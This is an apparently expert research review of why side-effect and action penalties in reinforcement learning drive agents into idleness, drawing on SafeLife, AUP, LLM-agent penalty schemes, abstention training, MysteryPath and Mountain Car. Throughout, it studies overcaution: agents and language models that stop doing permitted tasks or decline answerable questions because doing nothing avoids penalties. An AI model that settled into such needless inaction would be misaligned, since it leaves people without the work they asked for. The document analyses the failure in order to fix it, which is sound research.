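$$\text{score} = 75 \times \text{reward} + 25\left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right) - 200 \times \text{side effects}$$

Reward is the share of available points that the agent earns, and side effects are the share of existing patterns that it disrupts. A perfect agent scores about 100. An agent that never acts scores exactly 0, because it earns no points, disrupts no patterns and uses all 1,000 steps.

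A beginner does far worse than that. When Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents without any penalty, side effects fell by 30–50% early in training as the agents learned to focus on their goals. The trained agents still disrupted 27% of the patterns on append levels with spawners, so a beginner might disrupt 40%. If it also earned 5% of the reward and never found the exit, it would gain 3.75 points and lose 80, for a score of about −76. With that much damage, even an agent that earned the whole reward would score below 0 unless it also finished quickly.

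Partnership on AI asks competitors to use the side-effects measure only for evaluation, so agents can't have learned to stand still from the score itself. The score does show that doing nothing can be hard to outperform. In *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, a later sweep over penalty weights by Weights & Biases, every agent scored below 0 on the append levels with spawners.

Wainwright and Eckersley write that with larger penalties their agents "tend towards inaction and never complete their goals". But on still append levels, the agents with λ = 2 filled about a quarter of what they could have. They hadn't done enough to be allowed to exit, so their long episodes don't show that they were idle. Wainwright and Eckersley also note that episode lengths near 1,000 can mean an agent is either too cautious or too inept.

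Doing nothing can't be the best policy on most of these levels. Goal squares are exempt from the penalty, so filling one that is well away from any green pattern earns three points with no penalty, however large λ is. Filling the safe squares and then stopping may well be the best policy, because at λ = 2 the penalty for destroying two green cells is larger than the reward for filling a goal. The agents' results are consistent with this policy, but also with a learner that gave up too soon.

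On still levels, the prune agents withstood a heavy penalty better than the append agents. At λ = 2, the prune agents did 70% as much of their task as they did without a penalty, and the append agents did 56% as much. Wainwright and Eckersley mention that even a random agent can succeed at pruning given enough time, so an agent early in training finds rewards as well as penalties. This probably helps, though pruning is also the easier task without a penalty. On levels with spawners, the advantage is gone by λ = 1, where both kinds of agent did 29% of their task.

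### Discounting a distant reward

The agents discounted future rewards with γ = 0.97. A reward 100 steps away is worth $0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$ of its face value, while an immediate penalty counts in full. Three points for a goal square 100 steps away are therefore worth 0.14 points today. At λ = 1, the penalty for changing one green cell at the start of the trip is seven times as large.

In the navigation levels, where the exit is the only reward, a small penalty stopped most agents from completing the task. Agents reached the exit in 64% of episodes without a penalty, in 6.7% at λ = 0.1 and in 3.4% at λ = 0.2. Episodes without a penalty lasted 473 steps on average, and failed episodes lasted the full 1,000, so successful ones took roughly 175. Discounted over that many steps, the exit is worth about 0.005 points at the start, and the penalty for changing a single cell at λ = 0.1 is twenty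 times as large.

The exit is worth much more, relative to the penalty, to an agent that knows the way. The test grid is 26 by 26 cells and wraps around at its edges, so without walls no exit is more than 26 steps away. At that distance the exit is worth 0.45 points, which is more than the penalty for changing four cells at λ = 0.1. An unskilled agent undervalues the route because it would probably fail, as in the five rooms, and also because it would take so long to reach the exit.

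Discounting probably doesn't fully explain the navigation results. Weights & Biases varied γ as well as λ on these levels, expecting a higher γ to help agents find distant exits, but γ made little difference to the score and λ made much more. The agents also had no memory, and according to Wainwright and Eckersley they easily got caught in loops in front of obstacles.

The low γ had a purpose in the building tasks. Suppose a beginner puts a live cell in a goal square, earns three points, and accidentally destroys the cell ten steps later, losing three. With γ = 0.97, the later loss counts for only 2.21, so building is worth 0.79 overall, compared with 0.03 when γ = 0.999. At the higher γ, an agent that values actions based on its current, clumsy behaviour has almost no reason to build anything, and even a tiny side-effect penalty would make building look like a loss.

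Setting γ too low causes a different problem. Wainwright and Eckersley found that agents trained with a low γ guarded what they had already built and got stuck in positions that kept a pattern from collapsing. These agents stood still even without a side-effect penalty, because moving would have lost them points they already had. A γ of 0.97 limited both problems, but performance was sensitive to the value of γ, especially early in training, presumably because agents destroy so much of what they build at that stage.

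### Surroundings that change by themselves

Spawners make the simple penalty much less useful. It subtracts λ from the agent's reward for each yellow cell that appears where there was none at the start, even though the agent didn't cause the cell to appear.

The agent incurs most of this penalty shortly after a level begins, as the yellow region fills up. In training, reaching the exit takes the agent straight to another level, where it is penalised for the same growth again. If 40 yellow cells appear in the new level, the penalty is up to 20 points at λ = 0.5, compared with one point for the exit and whatever the agent can earn next. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore say that the penalty discourages agents from starting new episodes.

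The agents on prune levels with spawners behaved this way. At λ = 0.5 they removed an average of 70% of the red cells, so in at least 40% of episodes they must have passed the halfway mark, after which they were free to leave. Yet the average episode lasted 988 steps, compared with 131 without the penalty. The agents were also busy fighting the spawners, since the disruption of yellow patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91. A designer who looked only at episode length would think these agents were idle.

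At λ = 1.5 the agents were idle, removing 1% of the red cells and disturbing 1% of the green patterns. Their yellow side effects measured 0.11, about the same as for an agent that touches nothing. Such an agent scores above zero because random patterns never match exactly.

Idleness was probably not the best policy at that weight. The agent kept losing points to the yellow cells, and destroying the spawners would have saved it three times as many points as at λ = 0.5, where agents had learned to do so. The idleness therefore looks more like a failure of learning. This is uncertain, because the agents at λ = 0.5 also damaged green patterns along the way, and the paper does not report returns with the penalty included.

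Spawners also make the penalty noisy. Suppose a region has 50 yellow cells, each alive half the time at random. The agent's total penalty goes up or down by about 5λ from one step to the next. At λ = 1, that is more than the three points for filling a goal square. This noise hides the benefit of an occasional success, so the agent needs many more episodes to learn that doing the task increases its reward. The noise does not favour standing still, since it is equally large whatever the agent does, unless the agent destroys the spawners.

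### Testing for a failure of learning

If agents were always optimal, raising λ could only affect them in certain ways. Suppose one policy is optimal at $\lambda_1$, with task reward $R_1$ and deviation $D_1$, and another is optimal at a higher weight $\lambda_2$, with $R_2$ and $D_2$. Neither agent would gain by switching to the other's policy, so

$$R_1 - \lambda_1 D_1 \ge R_2 - \lambda_1 D_2 \quad\text{and}\quad R_2 - \lambda_2 D_2 \ge R_1 - \lambda_2 D_1$$

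Rearranging these gives

$$\lambda_1 (D_1 - D_2) \;\le\; R_1 - R_2 \;\le\; \lambda_2 (D_1 - D_2)$$

An optimal agent therefore gives up reward only if doing so reduces deviation. If an agent trained with a higher penalty earns less reward than one trained with a lower penalty but causes the same deviation, at least one of the two has failed to find its best policy.

Some of the SafeLife results look like such failures. On the prune levels, Weights & Biases found that λ hardly mattered while it was small. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly. Side effects fell to nearly zero only at slightly higher values of λ, and in between, the agents performed worse and caused more side effects. On the navigation levels, a λ of 0.1 cut successes by nine tenths, while green side effects rose from 0.62 to 0.65.

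The test is only approximate here because the penalty also counts yellow cells, which the published side-effects measure does not. An agent that destroys spawners may therefore lower its penalty while breaking more green patterns. Applying the test properly would require published data on the penalties the agents actually received. Even so, it would be odd for an optimal navigation agent to give up nearly all its successes and still do the same damage.

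*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) compares the simple penalty at λ = 0.3 with a new method, which trains a second agent purely to avoid side effects and pulls the main agent's action probabilities towards those of the second. On prune levels with changing patterns, the agent with the simple penalty caused very few side effects, but it did little and failed at the task. The agents trained with the new method learned the task.

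So the task was learnable on those levels with the same underlying algorithm. Scoring the successful agents with the simple penalty, as in the helicopter test, would show whether doing the task beat standing still at λ = 0.3, but Miret and colleagues don't report that comparison. On the other three kinds of level, the simple penalty at the same weight gave results broadly similar to those of the new method, so no single value of λ marks the start of inaction.

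### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the attainable utility penalty on SafeLife, in a method they call attainable utility preservation (AUP). The penalty is an average over $n$ auxiliary goals, meaning goals other than the task, so the agent's total reward at step $t$ is

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |Q_i(s_t,a_t) - Q_i(s_t,\varnothing)|$$

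The formula removes most of the trouble with spawners because it compares two expected values from the same state, so a yellow cell that would have appeared anyway adds nothing to the penalty. Unlike under the simple penalty, the no-op therefore incurs no penalty even when the surroundings change.

A single auxiliary goal was enough on SafeLife, and the researchers generated it automatically. An agent first took 100,000 random steps to collect views of the board. A neural network then learned to compress each view into one number, which became the auxiliary reward.

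The main training had two phases. In the first, an agent spent a million steps learning how much auxiliary reward it could get from each situation. In the second, a new agent spent 3.9 million steps learning the actual task with the AUP penalty. Because the new agent started out unskilled, its early mistakes could do harm in this phase.

The researchers compared AUP with four other conditions. Two had no penalty at all: ordinary PPO, and DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network. AUPproj replaced the learned auxiliary reward with a random one. The last, called Naive, used a penalty on changed cells much like that of Wainwright and Eckersley. Each kind of task had several sets of eight levels, and the researchers tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. These are the results for AUP relative to ordinary PPO:

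| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Append, still, easy | Higher from step 2.8 million | 28% of PPO's |
| Prune, still, easy | About equal | About 75% |
| Append, still, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Append, spawners | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

AUP agents could thus avoid much of the damage and still do the task. The figures vary a lot with the levels. In a separate set of runs on the easy append task, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward and caused just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28% of them.

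Naive earned less reward than AUP on all the still tasks, though it avoided side effects better on two of them. On the append levels with spawners, it usually earned nothing. According to the paper, these agents wandered erratically, but a reward curve at zero would look the same for them as for the idle agents that Wainwright and Eckersley trained at λ = 1.5.

### Raising the penalty gradually

During the second phase, the researchers raised λ linearly from 0.001 to 0.1. They intended the agent to learn the task first, while side effects carried almost no penalty, and then gradually learn to get the same reward with less damage. Designers of walking robots use similar schedules.

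The five-room example shows why this could work. With a penalty of 0.001 instead of 0.1, a random agent loses almost nothing on average by entering. Once the penalty reaches 0.1, entering is worthwhile only if the agent makes the safe move at least 62% of the time, but by then it has been able to practise without learning to stay outside.

The timing on the easy append task fits this explanation. The AUP agents caught up with ordinary PPO 1.4 million steps into the second phase, when λ was about 0.037, so they had learned the task before the penalty reached half its final weight. They also learned it faster than PPO had, and the researchers suspect that the penalty may have helped by guiding them towards useful behaviour.

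According to the paper's appendix on training details, an agent will choose inaction if λ is too large, because it won't have time to adapt. The experiments included final weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. At 0.5 the agents became more cautious, and at higher weights they stopped moving entirely. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis (2022), presents the same experiment.

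This experiment can't show whether the agents lacked time to adapt. All the runs had the same 3.9 million steps, so a higher final weight also meant a steeper rise. With a final weight of 0.1, λ reaches 0.1 only at the end of training. With a final weight of 1, it reaches 0.1 after about 390,000 steps, and with 5, after about 77,000. Agents in those two runs have less time to learn before the penalty reaches that level, but their final penalty may also be large enough to make standing still the best policy.

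A heavy enough AUP penalty can easily make doing nothing the best policy. Suppose the first goal square is 20 steps away and each step there causes a small deviation δ. Discounted to the start, the square's three points are worth 1.63 and the penalties on the way add up to 15.2λδ, so the trip is worthwhile only if λδ is below about 0.11. At λ = 0.1, each step may cause a deviation of up to 1.07, but at λ = 5 the limit is 0.02. The auxiliary values are also a neural network's estimates, so a harmless step may incur a small penalty through estimation error alone. The agents that stopped moving may therefore have found the best available policy, but the paper does not report the penalised returns needed to check this.

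No one in these studies varied the schedule while keeping the final weight fixed, so the designers' warning explains their choice but isn't backed by a controlled experiment. The settings for AUPproj list a constant λ of 0.001, but that condition also had a different auxiliary reward and never reached a high weight. Wainwright and Eckersley also raised their penalty gradually, and their agents still ended up idle at high weights, so a gradual rise doesn't guarantee that agents will stay active.

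A direct test would train one group of agents at λ = 0.1 from the first step and another with the usual rise to 0.1. If only the first group stood still, the early penalty would be the cause, since both groups would finish with the same objective. A second test could raise λ to 1 over ten times as many steps. If agents still stopped moving, too little training time would probably not be the reason.

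### Recent penalties with a free way out

Researchers still design side-effect penalties that are zero when the agent does nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the no-op as its baseline, as AUP does, but penalises only changes for the worse. It lists the zero penalty for not acting as one of the advantages of this baseline.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes an "inaction trap" for agents built on language models. The penalties cover specific forbidden actions, such as destructive commands or calling a customer outside business hours. Many current training methods have the model attempt the same task several times and reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail, they get the same task reward, and only the penalty makes their scores differ.

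If four failed attempts have 0, 1, 1 and 2 violations, the one without violations scores above average, and it may be the one in which the model gave up at once. Many of these methods also divide the scores by their standard deviation, so the four attempts count as +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, whatever the value of λ. Starting with a tiny λ, as AUP does, would therefore not weaken the push towards giving up in such a group. It could help only in groups where at least one attempt succeeds, because there the task reward outweighs a small penalty.

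In Li and Shi's experiments, training with the penalty alone reduced task success to zero in every run. Doing nothing is optimal when there is no task reward, so this was not a failure of learning. When the penalty was combined with a task reward, violations on a benchmark of command-line tasks fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode, and the agents took about three times as many productive actions. Task success was around 10% with or without the penalty, so these agents rarely finished a task but had not become passive. Li and Shi recommend pairing each penalty with a reward for the permitted alternative, and starting with a few demonstrations of good behaviour so that training has something to reinforce. Their paper is a preprint from a company that sells such agents, and they credit a coding agent with running the experiments and writing the paper.

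Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study a close parallel in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. A language model earns 1 for a correct answer, loses λ for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining, which corresponds to the no-op. If too many questions are hard for the model, answering everything loses points on average, so training makes it answer less. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, it also stops answering the ones it could get right. In an experiment with a small model, this happened within ten training updates.

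As at the door of the five rooms, the gradient shrinks along with the probability of taking the risky option. Che and colleagues prove that a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model, weakens by the same factor and so fails to pull the model back. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress on a training curve. As a remedy, they remove the penalty-free option of declining from training, so the model always has to answer and state its confidence. Once in use, it declines to answer when its confidence is too low.

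## MysteryPath: a small avoidable penalty that stops learning

The published SafeLife results often leave it unclear whether idle agents failed to learn or had found the best policy under a heavy penalty. Jai Malegaonkar, Rohan Patil and Henrik Christensen get a clearer answer from a smaller game in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, a preprint from August 2026. They trained the same agents with and without a tiny penalty for mistakes. The agents learned the task poorly without the penalty, but with it they stopped attempting the task at all.

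### An invisible path

Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues designed MysteryPath as a test of memory (*Memory Gym*, 2023). The agent moves on a grid, which is seven by seven cells according to *AGaLiTe* (2023), a study of another memory network. It can see its own position and the goal, but not the path from its starting cell to the goal. If it steps off the path, it falls and returns to the start. The path changes only between episodes, so the agent can find its way by trying cells and remembering which ones were safe.

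In the basic version, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal within 128 steps and nothing otherwise. In the penalty version, it also loses 1/128 for each step off the path. This has the same structure as a side-effect penalty because the agent can avoid losing reward by staying put, though it isn't strictly one, since a fall damages nothing.

Malegaonkar and colleagues trained six types of neural network with PPO. Five have memory: the older GRU and LSTM, and the newer RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2. The sixth has no memory and serves as a control. They trained each network ten times from different random starting points, using 20 million steps and the same settings for every run. They measured success as the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over the last fifth of training.

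Without the penalty, the networks with memory succeeded in 14–20% of episodes and the control in 6%. With it, every network's success rate was zero.

### Was standing still the best policy?

Malegaonkar and colleagues say that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because an agent can avoid every fall, but only an agent that already knows the path can do that. The path is invisible and new each time, so even an excellent agent has to try some cells and will sometimes fall. Searching therefore brings a small penalty that skill can't remove, which is the same condition that stopped the greedy Q-learner in the five rooms.

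The penalty is far too small to make standing still the best policy, though. With an exploration bonus called NovelD added to the penalised task, GatedDeltaNet reached the goal in 66% of episodes by the end of training and fell 6.7 times per episode. The total penalty for those falls was 6.7/128, or about 0.05. The discount factor is 0.995, so a success at the very last step would still be worth 0.53 at the start. Even if every success came that late, the agent's return excluding the bonus would be about 0.30. An agent that stands still gets 0, so GatedDeltaNet's collapse without the bonus was a failure of learning.

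The loss is less clear for the weaker networks. With a different bonus, GRU succeeded in 22% of episodes and fell 14 times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.11. After discounting, its return may have been barely above zero. For the network without memory, standing still may well be the best policy, because it can't remember which cells were safe.

An agent early in training does much worse than any of these agents. Ignoring discounting, an agent that falls on a quarter of its steps loses 0.25 over a full episode, so it has to reach the goal in about one episode in four to offset the penalty. None of the networks averaged a success rate that high after 20 million steps of training with neither the penalty nor a bonus. PPO evaluates a step by the reward that the agent's current behaviour collects afterwards, so trying a new cell appears to lower the total reward until the agent reaches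 the goal often enough to make up for its falls.

### Random actions without any falls

Over the last 80% of training, the typical penalised agent never fell, and its episodes lasted the full 128 steps. The collapse therefore happened within the first four million steps and didn't reverse in the remaining sixteen million.

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the agent's returns. The critic's error was close to zero because an agent that never falls and never reaches the goal always has a return of zero. A designer who watched only this error might think that training was going well. But the low error meant only that the critic accurately predicted the returns from the agent's current behaviour, and those predictions provided no signal for changing that behaviour.

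The agents also kept acting quite randomly, as measured by entropy, which is highest when an agent chooses all its actions equally often. Designers often add a small reward for entropy so that the agent doesn't settle on one action too soon, and Malegaonkar and colleagues did so with a weight of 0.008. But the agents spread their choices over actions that kept them on safe cells. For example, an agent that chooses evenly among three harmless actions and never tries a fourth still has 79% of the maximum entropy.

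So the agents didn't collapse into one repeated action. It is less clear whether they had a no-op. Malegaonkar and colleagues list four actions, one for each compass direction, but *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) gives a different list for the same game: move forward, turn left, turn right and do nothing. The second list would more easily explain how agents could act randomly without falling, because turning and doing nothing are always safe. With only compass moves, the agents would have had to keep walking into the edge of the grid or going back and forth between cells they had found to be safe. Removing the no-op wouldn't solve the problem in either case, because the agent could still turn on the spot or pace between safe cells.

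A related condition replaced the penalty with a reward of 0.1/128 each time the agent re-entered a cell it had already visited. These rewards could total at most 0.16, compared with 1 for reaching the goal, but success among the networks with memory still fell to 2–7%. The agent stays on familiar cells even when they look only slightly better than untried ones.

### How a penalty of 1/128 could be enough

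A penalty this small might be expected to have only a weak effect on learning. However, many versions of PPO rescale the advantages, the estimates of how much better or worse each action was than the agent's average. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a common detail of PPO programs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula as

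$$\tilde{A}_t = \frac{\hat{A}_t - \mu_A}{\sigma_A + \epsilon}$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage, $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation over a batch of experience, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

As with the language models whose attempts all failed, rescaling can cancel the penalty's small size. Until the agent finds the goal, the only rewards it receives are penalties, so after rescaling, a penalty of 1/128 pushes it away from untried cells as hard as a penalty of 1.

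Malegaonkar and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled advantages, even in the appendix that lists many of their other settings, and they plan to release the code only on publication. Suppose they didn't rescale them, and an agent has three safe actions and one that makes it fall. With an entropy weight of 0.008, training settles where each action's probability is proportional to $e^{A/0.008}$, with $A = -1/128$ for the fall and 0 for the rest. The agent would then still fall on 11% of its steps, or about 14 times in an episode. The actual agents didn't fall, so something probably increased the penalty's effect.

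Rescaling would do that, and its effect would grow as falls became rarer. If one step in a hundred is a fall and nothing else affects the rewards, $\sigma_A$ is only a tenth of the penalty and the fall has a rescaled advantage of about −10. An entropy weight of 0.008 could hardly offset that. This calculation is simplified, and other kinds of reward scaling could have a similar effect.

If the program rescales advantages, a penalty schedule offers little protection until the agent starts to earn task rewards. This may be why agents in SafeLife, where some rewards are easy to find, could learn under a schedule.

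Rescaling has known problems in other tasks. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) warns that a small $\sigma_A$ turns estimation noise into a large training signal. *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) found that rescaling harmed agents learning to navigate buildings, and tried setting a minimum of 1 for $\sigma_A$. This helped one of two networks and made no significant difference to the other. In MysteryPath, the same change would keep a tiny penalty tiny, so it would be an easy way to test whether rescaling caused the collapse.

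### Two exploration bonuses

An exploration bonus gives the agent extra reward for reaching situations that are new to it. Malegaonkar and colleagues tried two. The first, E3B, comes from *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022). It compares what the agent sees now with everything it has seen so far in the episode:

$$b_t = \phi(o_t)^\top C_{t-1}^{-1}\,\phi(o_t)$$

Here $\phi(o_t)$ is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to summarise the current observation, and the matrix $C_{t-1}$ accumulates the summaries from earlier in the episode. The bonus is large if the current summary is unlike the earlier ones. If each cell of the grid had its own entry in the summary, the bonus would be $1/(n+k)$, where $n$ counts the agent's earlier visits to that cell in the episode and $k$ is a small constant. An agent that stays in one place therefore gets a shrinking bonus. The matrix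 resets every episode, so places visited in earlier episodes become rewarding again.

The second bonus, NovelD, rewards moving from a more familiar situation to a less familiar one. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) explains that the bonus is never negative, so it doesn't penalize the agent for returning to familiar places. The agent can receive it only on its first visit to a situation in each episode. *BeBold* (2020), which proposed a very similar bonus, says that without this limit the agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by going back and forth across the edge of the area it knows.

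Both bonuses restored learning in the networks with memory. These are the average success rates:

| Network | No penalty, no bonus | Penalty only | Penalty and E3B | Penalty and NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
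| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

RetNet and GatedDeltaNet did about as well with the penalty and an exploration bonus as with the bonus alone, and far better than with neither. The penalty therefore did little harm to these networks once a bonus rewarded exploration. The bonus didn't help the network without memory, because that network couldn't remember which cells were safe.

E3B's average bonus per step was 2.6 times the penalty for one fall. NovelD's was only 0.3 times the penalty, yet GatedDeltaNet recovered equally well with either. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus doesn't have to outweigh the penalty. If they are right, designers could restore exploration with a bonus too small to change what the agent ultimately aims for.

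But this compares the average bonus per step with the penalty for a fall, and most steps aren't falls. GatedDeltaNet with NovelD lost about 0.05 per episode through falls. At 0.0023 per step, the bonus makes up for that in 23 steps, and an episode can last 128. NovelD also rewards only a few of the agent's steps. If ten first visits account for a full episode's bonus, each earns 0.03, nearly four times the penalty for a fall. The bonus may well have outweighed the penalty when the agent was deciding whether to try a new cell.

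The NovelD result shows that the bonus needn't exceed the penalty at every step. The agent may also need the bonus only for a while. In experiments on other tasks, *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) found that the E3B bonus fell once the agent began to earn the task reward. Switching the bonus off in MysteryPath after the first successes would test whether the task reward alone can keep the agent moving.

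Malegaonkar and colleagues also argue that the penalised agents never received the task reward, so they had nothing to learn from. As evidence, they report the time of first success for GRU and GatedDeltaNet, with three runs per condition. All twelve runs with a bonus reached the goal, and none of the six without one did.

The timing is puzzling, though. PPO collected 8,192 steps of experience before each update, and eleven of the twelve first successes came before the first update. A bonus can't affect an agent's behaviour until then, so the agents without one should have been about as likely to reach the goal by chance. Perhaps the researchers counted steps or successes differently than they describe. Or perhaps some of the penalised agents reached the goal early but still stopped trying, since a single success wasn't enough for the agent in the five rooms either.

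The bonuses can also cause problems. In the version of MysteryPath without a penalty, raising the weight of E3B from 0.03 to 0.1 reduced success to zero for both networks tested, although with only one short run each. When the agent earned 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, E3B lowered the average success of the five networks with memory from 49% to 39%, while NovelD raised it slightly, to 51%. In a room full of vases, a novelty bonus could also reward the damage that the penalty is meant to prevent, because a broken vase is a new sight.

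### Why MemoryS13 agents kept trying

In MemoryS13, the agent starts near an object such as a key or a ball. It has to walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at a junction. It earns a reward of 1 for the right choice, and guessing is right half the time. Episodes last up to 845 steps, and in the penalty version the agent loses 1/845 for almost every action.

The agents did not collapse under this penalty. GRU, LSTM and RetNet stayed at about 50% success, the level of guessing, with or without it. GatedDeltaNet fell from 76% to 68% and Mamba-2 from 86% to 79%, but both drops were small compared with the differences between runs. The network without memory rose from 35% to 50%. Three of its ten runs ended at zero without the penalty, and none did with it.

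Malegaonkar and colleagues explain the difference by saying that MemoryS13 has no place where the agent can stay without a cost. But in their appendix they describe one action, "done", as a "zero-cost sanctuary". An agent could choose it at every step and incur no cost.

A better explanation is that the reward is easy to find. An agent that walks to either object earns 0.5 on average, without learning to remember anything. Ignoring discounting, it earns more than it loses in penalties if it gets there within about 420 penalised actions. Even a clumsy agent can therefore find that moving is better than standing still, and the penalty on each move then encourages it to arrive sooner. In MysteryPath, by contrast, an agent has to find a whole sequence of safe cells before it earns anything.

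These comparisons come from one on-policy algorithm and from games with a few discrete actions. Malegaonkar and colleagues leave off-policy learners and continuous actions, such as the force on a motor, to later work.

### A penalty for seeing the same thing twice

A larger penalty can have the opposite effect if it applies to staying put. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, a language model learns to do household tasks in a text game, and it loses a fortieth of the success reward whenever the game's reply exactly repeats one from earlier in the episode. Relative to the success reward, this is about three times the MysteryPath penalty. The first impossible command in an episode isn't penalised, because the reply "Nothing happens." is still new. Later ones are, as is any other step that reveals nothing new, so the agent can't stay idle without being penalised.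 After 100 training steps with the penalty, 37% of replies in test episodes were repeats and the agent completed 58% of its tasks, compared with 59% and 39% without it. Each setting had only one training run. A penalty of a tenth of the success reward made training unstable, while a hundredth made no difference.

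## Continuous Mountain Car: the cost of accelerating before the goal is found

The MysteryPath agents learned on-policy and chose among a few discrete actions. Continuous Mountain Car, an older and very common test problem, shows a similar collapse in off-policy learners whose action is the amount of force applied to a car. The agent loses reward for using the engine, not for side effects. But as with a side-effect penalty under stepwise inaction, doing nothing carries no penalty at any step, while the agent loses reward for the actions that lead to the goal.

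### A weak car in a valley

The car starts at rest near the bottom of a valley, and the goal is near the top of the hill on its right. At each step the agent chooses a throttle $a$ between −1 (full force to the left) and 1 (full force to the right). *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) gives the equations for the car's velocity $v$ and position $x$:

$$v' = v + 0.0015\,a - 0.0025\cos(3x), \qquad x' = x + v'$$

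The engine changes the velocity by at most 0.0015 per step, while gravity can change it by up to 0.0025, so the car is too weak to drive straight up. At full throttle from the bottom of the valley, it gets about halfway to the goal and then rolls back. It has to rock back and forth to gain momentum.

The agent earns 100 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and loses $0.1a^2$ at every step, where $a$ is its throttle. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. Over a full episode, an idle agent loses nothing, while an agent that picks its throttle uniformly at random loses about 33, because $a^2$ averages one third. An agent at full throttle throughout loses 100, as much as the goal is worth.

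According to the equations, the car can reach the goal in about 80 steps at full throttle, with one push up the left slope and one run to the right. The penalty for those steps totals 8, which leaves a return of 92. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the trip is worth about 39 at the start. Standing still is therefore far from the best policy, and an agent that settles on it has failed to learn.

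### Why the reward is deceptive

Consider a simple family of policies that always push in the direction the car is already moving, with a fixed throttle. These are their approximate returns, calculated from the equations:

| Throttle | What happens | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The car never reaches the goal | 0 |
| 0.10 | The car never reaches the goal | −1 |
| 0.17 | The car never reaches the goal | −3 |
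| 0.20 | The car arrives after 300–400 steps | 98 |
| 1.00 | The car arrives after about 80 steps | 92 |

Below a throttle of about 0.18, the car can't climb to the goal even if it starts from rest at the far left edge of the track. An agent at 0.10 that tries slightly more and slightly less throttle does better with less, and this holds all the way down to zero.

This makes the reward deceptive, like the one in Deep Sea, because local improvements lead away from the best policy. As in the five rooms, the agent learns from penalties before it finds the goal, and here it learns to stop accelerating.

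The table also shows that successful policies score higher when they use less throttle, but the return drops by about 100 once the push is slightly too weak to get the car up the hill. An agent that already reaches the goal can therefore stop reaching it while learning to use less throttle.

### Experiments from 2018

The best-known experiments on this failure, reported in *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), used DDPG, then a leading algorithm for continuous actions. DDPG trains an actor network, which outputs one action for each state, and a critic network, which estimates $Q(s,a)$ for the actor's policy. Both networks train on random samples from a replay buffer of the agent's experience. To improve the actor, DDPG shifts each action in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

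Suppose the agent has never reached the goal and its actor is already close to standing still. Later costs are then nearly zero, so a well-trained critic estimates

$$Q(s,a) \approx -0.1a^2, \qquad \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a} \approx -0.2a$$

Before the car finds the goal, the gradient always points towards zero throttle. DDPG is off-policy, so its estimate for a push leaves out penalties from later exploration noise. PPO's estimates in MysteryPath did include later falls. Being off-policy doesn't help here, because the push itself is penalised even under a perfect policy. Greedy Q-learning collapsed for the same reason in the five rooms when the safe route carried a small penalty.

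Colas and colleagues tested DDPG with exploration noise added either to each action or to the parameters of the actor network. Parameter noise changes how the agent responds to whole ranges of situations. They compared both methods with a goal exploration process (GEP), a search that ignores the reward. GEP starts by running five episodes, each with random policy parameters. For every episode, it records the range of positions the car covered, the furthest point it reached and the energy it used. It then repeatedly picks a random combination of these features as a target, finds the past policy that came closest to it, and tries a slightly altered copy.

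They ran each method 1,000 times and recorded when the car first reached the goal. They stopped DDPG after 50,000 steps, or 50 full episodes.

| Method | First arrival at the goal |
|---|---|
| DDPG with action noise | Within 50,000 steps in 22% of trials |
| DDPG with parameter noise | Within 50,000 steps in 42% of trials |
| GEP, simple linear policy | After 3,875 steps on average |
| GEP, network of the same size as DDPG's | After 3,773 steps on average |

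GEP often succeeded during its first five episodes, when its policies were still random. If DDPG's chance of success was the same in every episode, it was about 0.5% with action noise and 1.1% with parameter noise, compared with around 20% for GEP.

### Did the costs suppress exploration?

Colas and colleagues attribute the gap to the deceptive reward. DDPG begins training after its first 100 steps, so by the end of the first failed episode it has made 500 updates based only on penalties for accelerating. GEP makes no such updates. On this reading, random behaviour would have been enough to find the goal, but DDPG's early updates trained it away from that behaviour.

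The first half of that explanation is sound, since the updates do push the throttle towards zero. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap these updates cause, because the methods also perturb behaviour differently. A random policy applies one rule for a whole episode, and if that rule happens to be "push the way the car is moving", the swings grow. Random throttle that changes from step to step may push against the motion as often as with it.

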